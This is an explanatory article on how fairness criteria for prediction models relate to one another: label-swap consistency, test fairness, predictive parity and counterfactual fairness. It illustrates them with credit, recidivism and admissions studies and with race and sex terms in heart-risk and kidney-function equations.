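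In the occupation task, consistency rose from 94.2% to 97.7%. Balanced accuracy went from 84.2% to 84.3%, a change well within the uncertainty. The gap between men and women in how often the model identified their occupation correctly shrank from 12.0 to 8.6 points, measured as a root-mean-square average over the 28 occupations. SenSR and the method from Garg and colleagues did almost as well.

Yurochkin and Sun suggest that ignoring gender may help a model avoid accidental associations between gender and occupation in the training data. It may also matter that a biography usually describes the person's work, so "she" or "he" adds little information about their occupation. No column in Adult indicates income as directly as a biography indicates occupation, and predictions there rely more on sex and its proxies. How much accuracy a model loses by being consistent therefore depends on how much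 predictive information the group label adds to the legitimate features.

### German Credit and the claim that the measure misleads

Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman (2024), in *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning*, argue that prediction consistency can give a false impression of fairness. They used the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 people, and compared a plain logistic regression with two versions trained for individual fairness. Both fairness-trained versions add the penalty

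½ Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))²

where f(xᵢ) is the prediction for person i, and Kᵢⱼ is larger the more alike two people are. Different predictions for similar people therefore cost the most. One version applies the penalty to the training and test records together. The other applies it to the training records first and then fine-tunes the model on the test records, without using their outcomes.

| Model | Consistency for sex | Consistency for age | Consistency for sex and age | False-negative rate |
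|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 0.940 | 0.920 | 0.880 | 52% |
| Penalty on all records together | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.915 | 76% |
| Penalty on training records, then test records | 0.963 | 0.937 | 0.891 | 74% |

Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues object that a model with no fairness training scored nearly as high as models designed to be fair. This is a good reason to report the plain model's score next to the fairness-trained one, because 0.96 is only a small improvement when the plain model scored 0.94. But it doesn't show a fault in the measure, because a plain model may depend only slightly on sex, in which case it should get a high score.

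Changing sex reversed 6.0% of the plain model's decisions, compared with 4.2% and 3.7% for the other two models, a reduction of about a third. The paper describes the plain model and the first penalised model as statistically the same for sex. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 percentage points worse to 4.0 points better for the penalised model, so the experiment was too small to tell whether they differ. The true interval is probably wider, because the analysis treats five cross-validation folds as independent samples.

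Their second argument uses an alternative measure, the fairness gain, which counts how many pairs of similar people with different true outcomes got the same prediction. A normalised version subtracts the score of the same model trained without the penalty. The normalised gains were only 0.027 and 0.019, which they take as evidence that the high consistency scores were misleading.

The fairness gain doesn't measure whether a prediction changes with a person's group label, because it never changes the label. The similarity threshold is also set so that every pair of people in the data counts as similar. A perfectly accurate model then gets a raw score of zero, because it gives different predictions to any two people with different outcomes. A model that gives everyone the same prediction gets the highest possible score.

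The raw score in fact follows from the error rates alone. Two people with different outcomes get the same prediction if the model is right about one and wrong about the other. For the model with the penalty on all records, which has a false-negative rate of 76.3% and a false-positive rate of 4.7%, this happens in

0.237 × 0.047 + 0.763 × 0.953 ≈ 74%

of such pairs. About 70% of the people in the data are good credit risks, so 42% of all pairs have different outcomes, and 42% of 0.74 is 0.31. That matches the reported fairness gain of 0.312, which suggests that they divided by all pairs instead of only those with different outcomes. Nobody's sex or age enters the calculation, so a small fairness gain can't show that a high consistency score is misleading.

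The false-negative rates are a better reason for caution. Both penalised models missed about three quarters of the positive cases, compared with half for the plain model, and their false-positive rates fell from 13% to about 5%. They therefore made at most about half as many positive predictions as the plain model. Their AUC barely changed, so they ranked people about as well but put far fewer above the threshold. When a model makes few positive predictions, there are few for a change of group label to reverse, so some of the gain in consistency may have come from the models moving closer to giving everyone the same prediction.

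These results all come from one small dataset. Each fold tests 200 people, so a consistency of 0.94 means about 12 decisions changed. Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They explain that the penalty needs a similarity for every pair of people, and that a bank marketing dataset with 30,488 records, or about 465 million pairs, was too large for their laptop.

### Newer work

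Zhao and Ng avoided most of that computation by linking only people within a set distance of each other, which let them apply the same kind of penalty to more than 46,000 Adult records. Their version penalises the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction for similar people. Consistency for husband/wife generally rose as they strengthened either penalty, and their version reached comparable levels with better predictive performance. They report the same trend for sex and race. This trend is hard to reconcile with their statement that the models did not receive the sensitive attributes, since such models should score exactly 1 throughout.

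They also retrained SenSR and SenSeI on Adult with a different network and different data preparation. Balanced accuracy was 76.7% for SenSR and 71.0% for SenSeI, compared with 78.9% and 76.8% in the original experiments. The original figures therefore apply to particular implementations, and a developer who adopts either method could lose a different amount of accuracy.

*CAFP* (2026) uses a simpler method, averaging a trained model's predictions across the group labels. If the model gives an applicant 78% when labeled a man and 71% when labeled a woman, the average is 74.5% under either label, so the model passes the column swap without retraining. A model trained without the label in effect weights the two predictions by how strongly the rest of the file suggests a man or a woman, which lets occupation and shopping history substitute for the label. Averaging with fixed weights prevents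 this.

Averaging over the sex column works only if the model captures the effect of sex through that column. If it captures the whole effect through "husband", the averaging changes nothing. *CAFP* describes insensitivity to the label as an approximation to counterfactual fairness. The approximation assumes that any unfair influence of the attribute shows up directly in the prediction.

Other recent papers measure reliance on proxies alongside consistency. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) studies models that organisations train jointly when they hold different features of the same people. It reports accuracy, the average change in output and the share of reversed decisions. It also reports how often an attacker can infer the sensitive attribute from the model's internal representation of a person. This last measure could reveal a model that has replaced the label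 with proxies.

*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) applies a similar check to photographs of faces. The researchers used an image generator to change people's hair length and counted how many predictions changed. Like exchanging "husband" and "wife", changing hair length tests directly for a dependence that changing only the sensitive attribute can miss.

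## How the test relates to test fairness and predictive parity

A label test compares a model's predictions for one record under two group labels. Test fairness and predictive parity compare the later outcomes of different people who received the same score or decision. A model can pass either kind of test and fail the other, and for some populations no model can pass both.

### Two criteria based on outcomes

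Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines both criteria for scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Write S for the score, G for the group label and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the predicted event happens. For the bank, that event is repayment. A score has test fairness if, for every value s and any two groups A and B,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

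Under test fairness, if 78% of the men with a certain score repay, so do 78% of the women with that score. The first version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016), took the name "test fairness" from educational and psychological testing. The 2017 version calls the same condition calibration.

Predictive parity is the corresponding condition for decisions. If t is the threshold for a positive prediction, it requires

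P(Y = 1 | S ≥ t, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S ≥ t, G = B)

Each side is the group's positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct. To estimate it, an auditor calculates the share of approved applicants in each group who repaid.

Test fairness is harder to check because few people have exactly the same score, so the auditor sorts scores into bins and compares the groups within each bin. Suppose 200 men and 100 women score between 0.70 and 0.79, and 150 of the men and 78 of the women repay. The repayment rates are 75% and 78%, but the three-point difference has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is too uncertain to show whether the score is test fair in this range. Wide bins can also produce a difference when the score is test fair, for example if the men in this bin mostly score near 0.79 and the women near 0.70. Predictive parity has this problem in an extreme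 form because it puts everyone above the threshold into a single bin.

Checking either criterion requires outcomes, so a bank can check predictive parity at its current threshold but can't check test fairness for the lower scores of people it refused. But neither check requires access to the model. This mattered in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) reports that the journalists had the scores, criminal histories, races and later offences of 11,575 defendants, but neither the precise inputs nor the model. They could compare outcomes between groups, but they couldn't change a defendant's recorded race and run the model again.

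Calibration within groups requires test fairness and also requires the scores to be correct as probabilities. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) give an example in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Of the men given a probability z of having some property, a fraction z should have it, and likewise for the women. If 70% of men and 70% of women with a score of 0.90 repay, the score is test fair but too high for both groups. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and aren't probabilities, so they can be test fair but not calibrated in this sense.

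Calibration across the whole population is weaker still. If equal numbers of men and women have a score of 0.90, and 95% of those men and 85% of those women repay, the score is right on average but too low for the men and too high for the women.

### Applicants for whom no model passes both

Suppose half of a bank's applicants belong to group A and half to group B. Half of each group has a low income and half has a high one. These are the shares who would repay:

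| Income | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 40% |
| High | 80% | 60% |

One model uses income and the group label, and its scores match these rates exactly. It is test fair because the only score that occurs in both groups is 0.6, and 60% of the people with that score repay in each group. But changing the label changes every applicant's score by 0.2. At a threshold of 0.55, people with low incomes get a loan if their label is A but not if it is B, so changing the label changes half of all decisions.

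A second model doesn't use the group label, so its best estimate is the average of the two groups' repayment rates, which is 0.5 for a low income and 0.7 for a high one. This model has perfect prediction consistency but isn't test fair. Of the people who score 0.5, 60% repay in group A and 40% in group B. Of those who score 0.7, 80% repay in group A and 60% in group B.

The first model gives the same record two scores that differ by 20 points, depending on the group label. Removing the label, as the second model does, leaves a 20-point difference in repayment rates between groups of people with the same score.

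Neither model has predictive parity at the 0.55 threshold. The first approves everyone in group A, of whom 70% repay, and the high earners in group B, of whom 60% repay. The second approves only high earners, of whom 80% repay in group A and 60% in group B.

Every consistent model based on income alone, however sophisticated, fails both test fairness and predictive parity for these applicants. Low and high incomes are as common in group A as in group B, so the people with any given score have the same mix of incomes in both groups, and so do the people who get a loan. Whatever the mix, group A repays 20 percentage points more often.

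### When a consistent score is also test fair

The conflict arises because the label helps to predict repayment even among people with the same income. Now suppose that it doesn't, so that for every combination of features x and every group a,

P(Y = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

Once the features are known, the label gives no further information about the outcome. In this case the score s(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) satisfies both criteria. The proof takes four steps:

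1. The formula for s(x) does not contain the label, so every probability gap is zero and the score is consistent.
2. Take all the people in group a whose score is s. They may have different features, but among those with features x, the share who repay is P(Y = 1 | X = x, G = a).
3. By assumption, this equals P(Y = 1 | X = x), which is the score s.
4. Since the share is s for every combination of features, it is also s for all these people together. This is true in every group, so the score is test fair.

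The proof shows that the score is calibrated within each group as well.

An exact model that uses the label, with p(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, G = a), is always test fair. Its probability gaps equal the real differences in outcome rates between the groups at each x, so it is consistent only if those differences are zero.

Passing both tests doesn't prove that the label is irrelevant, because differences between the groups can cancel out. Suppose half of each group rents and half owns a home. Among renters, 60% of group A and 40% of group B repay. Among owners, 40% of group A and 60% of group B repay. A model that ignores the label and scores everyone at 0.5 is consistent, and it is test fair because half of each group repays. Yet the label would help predict repayment for every applicant.

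Whether the label matters also depends on which features the model has. Suppose 80% of people with no missed payments repay, compared with 40% of those who have missed one, regardless of group. Half of group A and three quarters of group B have missed a payment. A model that uses payment history can be both consistent and test fair. A consistent model without it or any other useful feature has to give everyone the same score, and it isn't test fair because 60% of group A and 50% of group B repay. A bank whose consistent model isn't test fair may therefore be able to fix this by collecting better features instead of adding the label.

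Baer and colleagues describe a similar case, in which race affects credit ratings, and repayment depends only on the credit rating and the loan's interest rate. A score based on both is test fair if it recovers the true chance of repayment, which no lender knows exactly. Their example also includes hair colour, which is related to repayment only through race. A model that used hair colour would pass a column swap, but it would in effect be using an imprecise proxy for race.

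The result is different for counterfactual fairness. In the earlier loan example, men earned £4,000 more than equally skilled women. The income-only classifier passed the column swap, while the one that added 0.08 for women was counterfactually fair. Suppose repayment depends only on skill, and the counterfactually fair classifier's scores are correct. Then a woman earning £32,000 is more skilled than a man earning the same, and she has an 86% chance of repaying while he has a 78% chance. The income-only classifier gives both 0.78, so it isn't test fair, but the counterfactually fair classifier is.

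If repayment instead depends on income itself, the man and the woman on £32,000 both have a 78% chance of repaying, so the income-only classifier is test fair and the counterfactually fair one gives the woman too high a score. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) proves more general results. Under some technical assumptions, it shows which causal structures make counterfactual fairness equivalent to calibration, statistical parity or equal error rates.

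### Predictive parity and the mix of scores

Predictive parity can fail even when a score is consistent, test fair and calibrated within groups. Suppose the label gives no extra information about repayment, and the features produce only two scores, 0.9 and 0.6. In group A, 80% of applicants score 0.9 and 20% score 0.6. In group B, the proportions are 20% and 80%. If the bank approves everyone, the shares who repay are

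Group A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%

Group B: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 66%

Changing the label would not affect anyone's score or decision, and people with the same score are equally likely to repay in both groups. The rates differ only because a larger share of the borrowers in group B have the lower score. If the bank raised its threshold to 0.75, it would approve only people who score 0.9. In each group, 90% of them would repay, so predictive parity would hold.

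In the 2016 version, Chouldechova missed this possibility and stated that test fairness implies equal positive predictive values. She corrected the error in the 2017 version and noted that the implication holds when the score has only two values, one for each decision.

Enforcing predictive parity can also make decisions depend on the group label. Suppose the bank keeps approving everyone in group A and wants to bring group B up to 84%. It would have to refuse 15 of every 16 people in group B who score 0.6, while approving everyone in group A with the same score. Overall, it would refuse three quarters of group B. The bank could avoid using the label by refusing everyone who scores 0.6, but it would still lose most of its customers in group B.

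### Base rates and error rates

Chouldechova connects predictive parity to error rates with an identity that holds within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, the share of its members for whom Y = 1, and PPV is its positive predictive value. FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of people with Y = 0 who get a positive prediction. FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of people with Y = 1 who get a negative prediction. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't also have the same FPR and the same FNR unless the classifier is perfect.

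The difference in reoffending rates explains much of the argument about COMPAS. ProPublica objected that 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend had a high-risk score, compared with 23% of the White ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants found that the scores were approximately test fair and had predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 or higher. But 51% of the Black defendants had reoffended, compared with 39% of the White ones. With those base rates, equal predictive values and equal false-negative rates would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. These figures don't show whether COMPAS would have scored anyone differently under another race label.

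A model can lose predictive parity without changing, because predictive parity depends on base rates. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies what happens when outcomes become more or less common in one group, but the mix of features among people with each outcome stays the same. Suppose a bank approves 80% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, in both groups. If 70% of each group would repay, the positive predictive value is 86% for both. If a recession then lowers the share who would repay in group B to 50%, group B's positive predictive value falls to 73%. If the model is frozen, each record's score under each label stays the same, and so does the gap between those scores. The average gap could still change if the recession changed who applied.

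### Three tests on one credit model

Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, applied all three tests to one classifier. They trained a logistic regression on the German Credit data to predict who had good credit, with sex as one of the inputs, and evaluated it using ten-fold cross-validation.

The positive predictive value was 0.73 for men and 0.74 for women. Verma and Rubin considered this difference minor and concluded that the classifier had predictive parity. The false-negative rate was 14% for both sexes, but the false-positive rate was 70% for men and 55% for women. The classifier was therefore more likely to approve a man with bad credit than a woman with bad credit.

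The identity shows how predictive values can be so similar when error rates differ so much. The published figures imply that about 69% of the men and 65% of the women had good credit, so approving everyone would have given predictive values of 0.69 and 0.65. The classifier's values were only slightly better, at 0.73 and 0.74. When predictive values are this close to the base rates, small differences in predictive values or base rates can produce large differences in false positives.

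To check test fairness, Verma and Rubin sorted the scores into 11 bins and compared the share of men and women in each bin who had good credit. From a score of 0.2 upwards, the shares differed by at most ten percentage points. In the lowest two bins, all of the men had good credit, but only 50% and 30% of the women did. They concluded that the classifier was test fair for high scores but not for low ones. The lowest two bins probably contain very few men, since a working classifier should not give its lowest scores to many men with good credit, but the paper doesn't report how many. The negative predictions as a whole are firmer evidence of a difference, since 51% of the men predicted to have bad credit actually had good credit, compared with 37% of the women.

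Verma and Rubin then copied each applicant's record, changing only the sex. The prediction changed for 8.8% of applicants, so decision consistency was 91.2%. The classifier therefore failed the label test (which they call causal discrimination), although it had satisfied predictive parity and partly satisfied test fairness.

The 8.8% is hard to reconcile with the model's published coefficients. These are −0.04 for married men, −0.14 for divorced men and −0.08 for married or divorced women. The largest difference between a man's coefficient and a woman's is 0.06, which can't change a predicted probability by more than 1.5 percentage points. For 8.8% of decisions to change, about one applicant in eleven would need a score that close to the threshold. One possible explanation is that the women's copies became single men, whose coefficient is 0.16. The predicted probability could then change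 by up to six percentage points, but the copies would differ from the originals in marital status as well as sex.

They also retrained the model without the entry for sex. Swapping that entry then changed no decisions, which they took as evidence that no other feature was acting as a proxy for sex. But a model that doesn't use the entry will always pass this test, even if it uses proxies, so the result doesn't support their conclusion.

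A more basic problem is that the German Credit file has no separate column for sex, only one that combines sex with marital status. Verma and Rubin found no single women in it, so they compared married and divorced people. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes the file, originally described one of the codes in this column as "female". But its corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019), explains that single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover a person's sex from the column. The "women" in the study therefore probably include single men. The same problem affects any other result for sex from these data, including the consistency scores for sex in the experiment by Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues.

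According to the corrected documentation, the file also contains a far higher share of bad credits than the bank had. Positive predictive values depend on the base rate, so even a correct comparison of 0.73 with 0.74 would not show that predictive parity held among the bank's customers.

Joshi's study of reoffending allows a similar comparison across four models. A positive prediction here is that the person will not reoffend. The third column shows how much higher the positive predictive value was for White people than for Black people. A low p-value in the last column is evidence against test fairness.

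| Model | Decisions changed by swapping race, out of 25,750 | Difference in positive predictive value | p-value for test fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69 | 5.0 points | below 0.001 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 619 | 2.8 points | below 0.001 |
| Random forest | 681 | 1.2 points | below 0.001 |
| Gradient boosting | 717 | 1.2 points | 0.089 |

The logistic regression depended least on race but was furthest from predictive parity. Gradient boosting changed the most decisions when the race label changed, and it was the only model with no clear evidence against test fairness.

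Gradient boosting and linear discriminant analysis probably produced better results because they made better use of the other features, not because they used race. Gradient boosting was right 73.7% of the time, compared with only 65.6% for logistic regression. In gradient boosting and linear discriminant analysis, recording someone as Black mostly or always made the prediction more favourable, which would tend to lower the positive predictive value for Black people and widen the difference.

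### Which criterion should give way

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that consistency often should not be required. They call it "anti-classification", and their formal definition is the same as perfect decision consistency. In their main example, a woman is usually less likely to later commit a violent crime than a man with a similar criminal record. A score that ignores sex can therefore overestimate women's risk, so Wisconsin has adopted separate tools for men and women.

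Suppose that among defendants with a certain history, 40% of men and 20% of women would reoffend, and four fifths of these defendants are men. A score that ignores sex gives all of them a 36% risk. If a court detains everyone at 30% or above, it will detain women whose real risk is 20%. The score passes the label test because it ignores sex, but it is hard to see how that benefits these women.

Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using the group label if it helps, and then applying one threshold to everybody. This policy gives test fairness if the estimates are accurate. It is inconsistent wherever the label changes the prediction, and it doesn't guarantee predictive parity, as the 84% and 66% example shows.

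Their argument is easiest to accept when the label helps a person whom the court would otherwise treat too harshly. The same policy can also harm people. In the example with low and high incomes, a bank with a threshold of 0.45 would approve everyone if its model ignored the label. With the more accurate model, which uses the label, it would refuse the low earners in group B. Four in ten of them would have repaid, and each could complain that the bank would have approved an identical application from group A. A defender of accuracy can answer that every prediction judges people by the record of others like them, including predictions based on income. Whether that answer is good enough depends on why a society treats sex or race as sensitive, which we can't determine from any of the three criteria.

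Accuracy also depends on correct outcome data. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that US authorities often arrest and convict Black and White people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor drug crimes. Suppose 30% of each group will commit an offence, but the police catch two thirds of the offenders in one group and one third in the other. The recorded rates are then 20% and 10%. A model that uses the label to reproduce these rates will pass a check of test fairness, because the check relies on the same distorted records. A model without the label or any proxies would give both groups the same score, correctly showing no difference between them. The case for using the label is much weaker when the recorded outcomes reflect differences in how the authorities treat each group.

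Even passing all three tests offers limited protection. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. Suppose a bank scores applicants only by the repayment rate where they live, which is 80% in one neighbourhood and 60% in another, regardless of group. The bank requires a score of at least 75%, so it approves everyone in the first neighbourhood and no one in the second. Changing an applicant's group label doesn't change the prediction, applicants with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups, and 80% of borrowers in each group repay. Yet if most members of a minority live in the second neighbourhood, the bank refuses most of them, including people whose income and credit history would show they are very likely to repay. An auditor would find the problem only by asking why the bank ignores income and credit history.

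The strongest argument for predictive parity concerns what happens after a decision. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) ask whether someone who has already received a decision would prefer to belong to another group. Under their version of predictive parity, which also covers negative decisions, a decision is equally good evidence about a person in every group. For example, an observer who knows that someone got a loan has no reason to trust them more or less because of their group. Patty and Penn prove that when this parity holds, nobody who has received a decision would prefer to be in another group, as long as people's preferences don't themselves depend on group membership.

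They connect equal error rates to the same question asked before the decision. The label test also concerns the time before the decision, but it holds a person's features fixed, whereas error rates hold the outcome fixed. In the 84% and 66% example, no applicant would gain from a different label. But someone who knew only which group each borrower belonged to would consider a borrower from group B a worse risk than one from group A.

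Some developers hope to avoid choosing by using the label during training and withholding it from the finished model. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines this strategy, which aims to remove both treatment disparity, where a model formally treats groups differently, and impact disparity, where the groups get different results. The finished model passes a column swap, and training pushes it to approve similar shares of each group.

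Lipton and colleagues show that such a model can only narrow the difference through proxies. In their simulation of 2,000 job applicants, past employers had hired on experience alone. On average, men had more experience and women had longer hair. The trained model nearly equalised the hiring rates for men and women by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years' experience because their hair was short, and accepted some less experienced men because theirs was long.

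Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The data covered about 9,000 applicants, half of whom they held out for testing. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so they introduced bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained one model in the ordinary way and another to reduce the resulting disparity without seeing applicants' sex. The second model rejected 43 applicants whom the first had accepted. Five of these were women whose other features resembled men's, so a method meant to help women harmed some of them.

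They propose instead to use the label openly, by setting a different threshold for each group. They prove that this gives the highest possible accuracy for any required limit on the difference in acceptance rates. To narrow the difference, a university has to accept more women or fewer men. It loses the least accuracy by changing the decisions closest to the threshold, which means lowering the threshold for women and raising it for men. Without sex as an input, a model can only estimate which applicants these are. Separate thresholds also keep the ranking within each group. If there are enough places, the university can lower the women's threshold without raising the men's, so that no applicant loses a place they would otherwise have had.

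In the admissions data, the ordinary model accepted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The model that did not take sex as an input could raise this to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. In the Adult income data, women's rate was 31% of men's under the ordinary model and 29% under the model without sex as an input. Separate thresholds raised it to 52.9% with the same accuracy.

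Separate thresholds fail a test of decision consistency by design, and they aren't meant to achieve predictive parity. Accepting women with lower scores reduces the share of accepted women who turn out to be qualified. But separate thresholds don't change the underlying probabilities, so those can remain test fair. They also make the preference visible as two numbers that people can debate.

Corbett-Davies and Goel would also let the model use the label, so the two papers differ mainly over the threshold. They start from a single threshold, but accept that lenders or universities may sometimes have good reasons for different standards. Lipton and colleagues show how to equalise acceptance rates with the smallest loss of accuracy, but don't claim this is always right. They acknowledge that treating groups differently can correct for past discrimination in one setting and be a form of discrimination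 in another, citing the treatment of Asian applicants to American universities as an example.

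## Clinical and insurance scores that use group labels

For more than a decade, doctors following American guidelines entered a patient's race when estimating the risk of a heart attack or stroke. The pooled cohort equations, introduced in 2013, are four separate formulas for Black women, White women, Black men and White men. Each one calculates a ten-year risk from age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes. Doctors were to discuss statins, which lower cholesterol, with patients whose risk was above 7.5%. The formulas are public, so anyone can test them by entering the same patient twice and changing only the race.

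### Heart risk under two races

Vasan and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Differences in estimates for 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease*, did this on a large scale. They combined values of each risk factor to create 51,840 invented patients, then calculated each patient's risk as Black and as White, keeping sex fixed. They also relabelled real people from NHANES, a survey of the US population, and from a Framingham Heart Study group whose members were all White. They dropped estimates below 1% or above 30% from all three groups, as the guidelines advised. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

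| Records tested | Number | Above 7.5% only as Black | Above 7.5% only as White | Decision consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented men | 30,565 | 6,357 | 391 | 77.9% |
| Invented women | 29,515 | 6,543 | 318 | 76.8% |
| NHANES participants | 550 | 65 | 8 | 86.7% |
| Framingham participants | 1,272 | 121 | 17 | 89.2% |

The results for real people are the better guide to practice, because the invented patients give rare combinations of risk factors the same weight as common ones, as uniform draws from a schema do. Among NHANES participants whose predicted risk was above the threshold only when they were labeled Black, the median gap was between 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points, depending on their sex and actual race, compared with about six points among the invented patients. Even so, changing only the race label moved one in eight NHANES participants across the threshold.

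Because each group has its own formula, the effect of race depends on the rest of the record and can't be described by a single "race adjustment". For example, a hypothetical 40-year-old woman who has diabetes and takes medicine for high blood pressure has a predicted risk of 30% if she is Black and 3% if she is White. For an 80-year-old woman who takes the same kind of medicine but doesn't have diabetes, the predicted risk is 6% if she is Black and 26% if she is White.

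Vasan and van den Heuvel call differences of this size biologically implausible, which seems right for the extreme cases. But their study had no data on who later fell ill, so it can't show which of a patient's two estimates was more accurate. They cite earlier work in which newer data and less overfitting shrank the racial differences without eliminating them, so some of the gap probably came from how statisticians had fitted the formulas.

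The 2026 US cholesterol guideline replaced the pooled cohort equations with PREVENT, a set of equations that omits race but keeps sex. Khan and Eaton write in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* that doctors should now recommend treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% and can consider it from 3%. According to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026*, PREVENT ranks patients about as well as the old equations and estimates their risk substantially more accurately in every demographic subgroup. The formulas therefore became both more consistent and more accurate. That doesn't prove that dropping race improved them, because PREVENT also takes kidney function into account. A study of 11,638 people comes closer to isolating the effect of race. The medical news site MDedge reports that equations using social circumstances instead of race ranked people within each group about as well as the race-specific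 ones. However, a formula can rank people well while overestimating everyone's risk.

The change also affected who gets treatment. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, applied the old and new rules to survey data on 24,199 adults. Under the 5% threshold, about 3.0 million fewer Americans would take a statin or qualify for one. That share would fall by 4.3 percentage points among Black adults and 1.5 points among White adults. It would fall by 4.0 points among men and rise by 0.6 points among women. If doctors also followed the guideline's weaker recommendations, the share would rise in every group, but by less among Black adults (6.2 points) than among White adults (12.5 points).

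Diao and colleagues think the removal of race probably explains the pattern for Black adults. The pattern worries them because Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease more often than White Americans and are already less likely to receive the statins that guidelines recommend. But some of the people who no longer qualify may never have needed statins, if the old formula overestimated their risk. Survey data can't distinguish these people from those who will now miss a treatment that would have helped.

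### One patient's kidney estimate

Kidney medicine offers a simpler case, because there the race term was a single multiplier. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. Suppose a 55-year-old man has a creatinine level of 3.5 milligrams per decilitre, a sign of severe kidney disease. The standard equation from 2009 gives

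GFR = 141 × (3.5/0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^55 × 1.159 if the patient is Black

The result is 18.5 without the last factor and 21.5 with it, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size, so the gap is 3.0. The label test works the same way here, although the output isn't a probability.

That gap could delay a transplant. US patients start to accumulate waiting time once their GFR falls below 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Under the 2009 equation, this man would reach that threshold at a creatinine level of about 3.3 if he were recorded as not Black, and about 3.7 if he were recorded as Black.

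According to *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*, researchers added the multiplier because earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR. Without an adjustment, the equation would underestimate Black patients' kidney function. The article also reports that later work attributed the difference more to culture than to biology.

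In July 2020, two American kidney organisations set up a task force to reconsider the practice. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes ten months of work, in which the task force compared the alternatives on six criteria, including accuracy against measured GFR and the consequences for care. It recommended that every US laboratory switch at once to a new equation, which researchers had refitted without race. For the same man, this gives

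GFR = 142 × (3.5/0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^55 = 19.8

whatever his race. His waiting time would start at a creatinine level of about 3.5.

If the task force had deleted the multiplier instead of refitting the equation, everyone with his age and creatinine would get 18.5. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites evidence that deleting the multiplier increases the underestimation of kidney function in Black adults. The refitted result lies between the two old ones, as expected from a model that has to average over a missing label. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, says that the 2021 equation slightly overestimates GFR in non-Black people and underestimates it in Black people. The 2009 equation was more accurate for non-Black people.

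In June 2022, the organisation that runs the US transplant network also required race-neutral estimates for all new registrations, and centres later had to restore lost waiting time to Black patients already on the list. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports on this change at one hospital, where 274 Black patients were eligible. Of these, 109 regained time, 2.7 years on average and 21 years in one case. A three-point gap in the score had delayed some patients by years. Another 104 regained no time, even with the corrected formula, because the necessary laboratory records were not available.

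A different blood test may avoid the conflict between accuracy and consistency. Estimates from cystatin C, a protein in the blood, do not depend on race or ancestry, as *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations* notes, though the test is fairly expensive and not widely available. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled studies of equations that combine creatinine and cystatin C. The average error was 1.8 units in the same direction for Black and non-Black participants, but the 95% interval for Black participants was wide, from −6.1 to 2.6. If this result holds up, the conflict came largely from relying on creatinine alone.

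The 2021 equation passes the test for race but still uses sex, so it fails the test for sex. With the same age and creatinine, a woman gets an estimate of 14.8 and a man gets 19.8. This difference is larger than the difference by race under the old equation.

### When a useful label is justified

The sex term is usually defended on the grounds that women have less muscle on average and produce less creatinine, so the same blood level is a sign of weaker kidneys in a woman than in a man. Heart specialists make a similar distinction in PREVENT, which dropped race and kept sex. Vasan and van den Heuvel object to race in the old equations but did not test how changing the patient's sex affects the prediction. European doctors use a heart score called SCORE2, which has separate versions for men and women, but *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues,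 2025) cites studies in which it still performed differently by sex.

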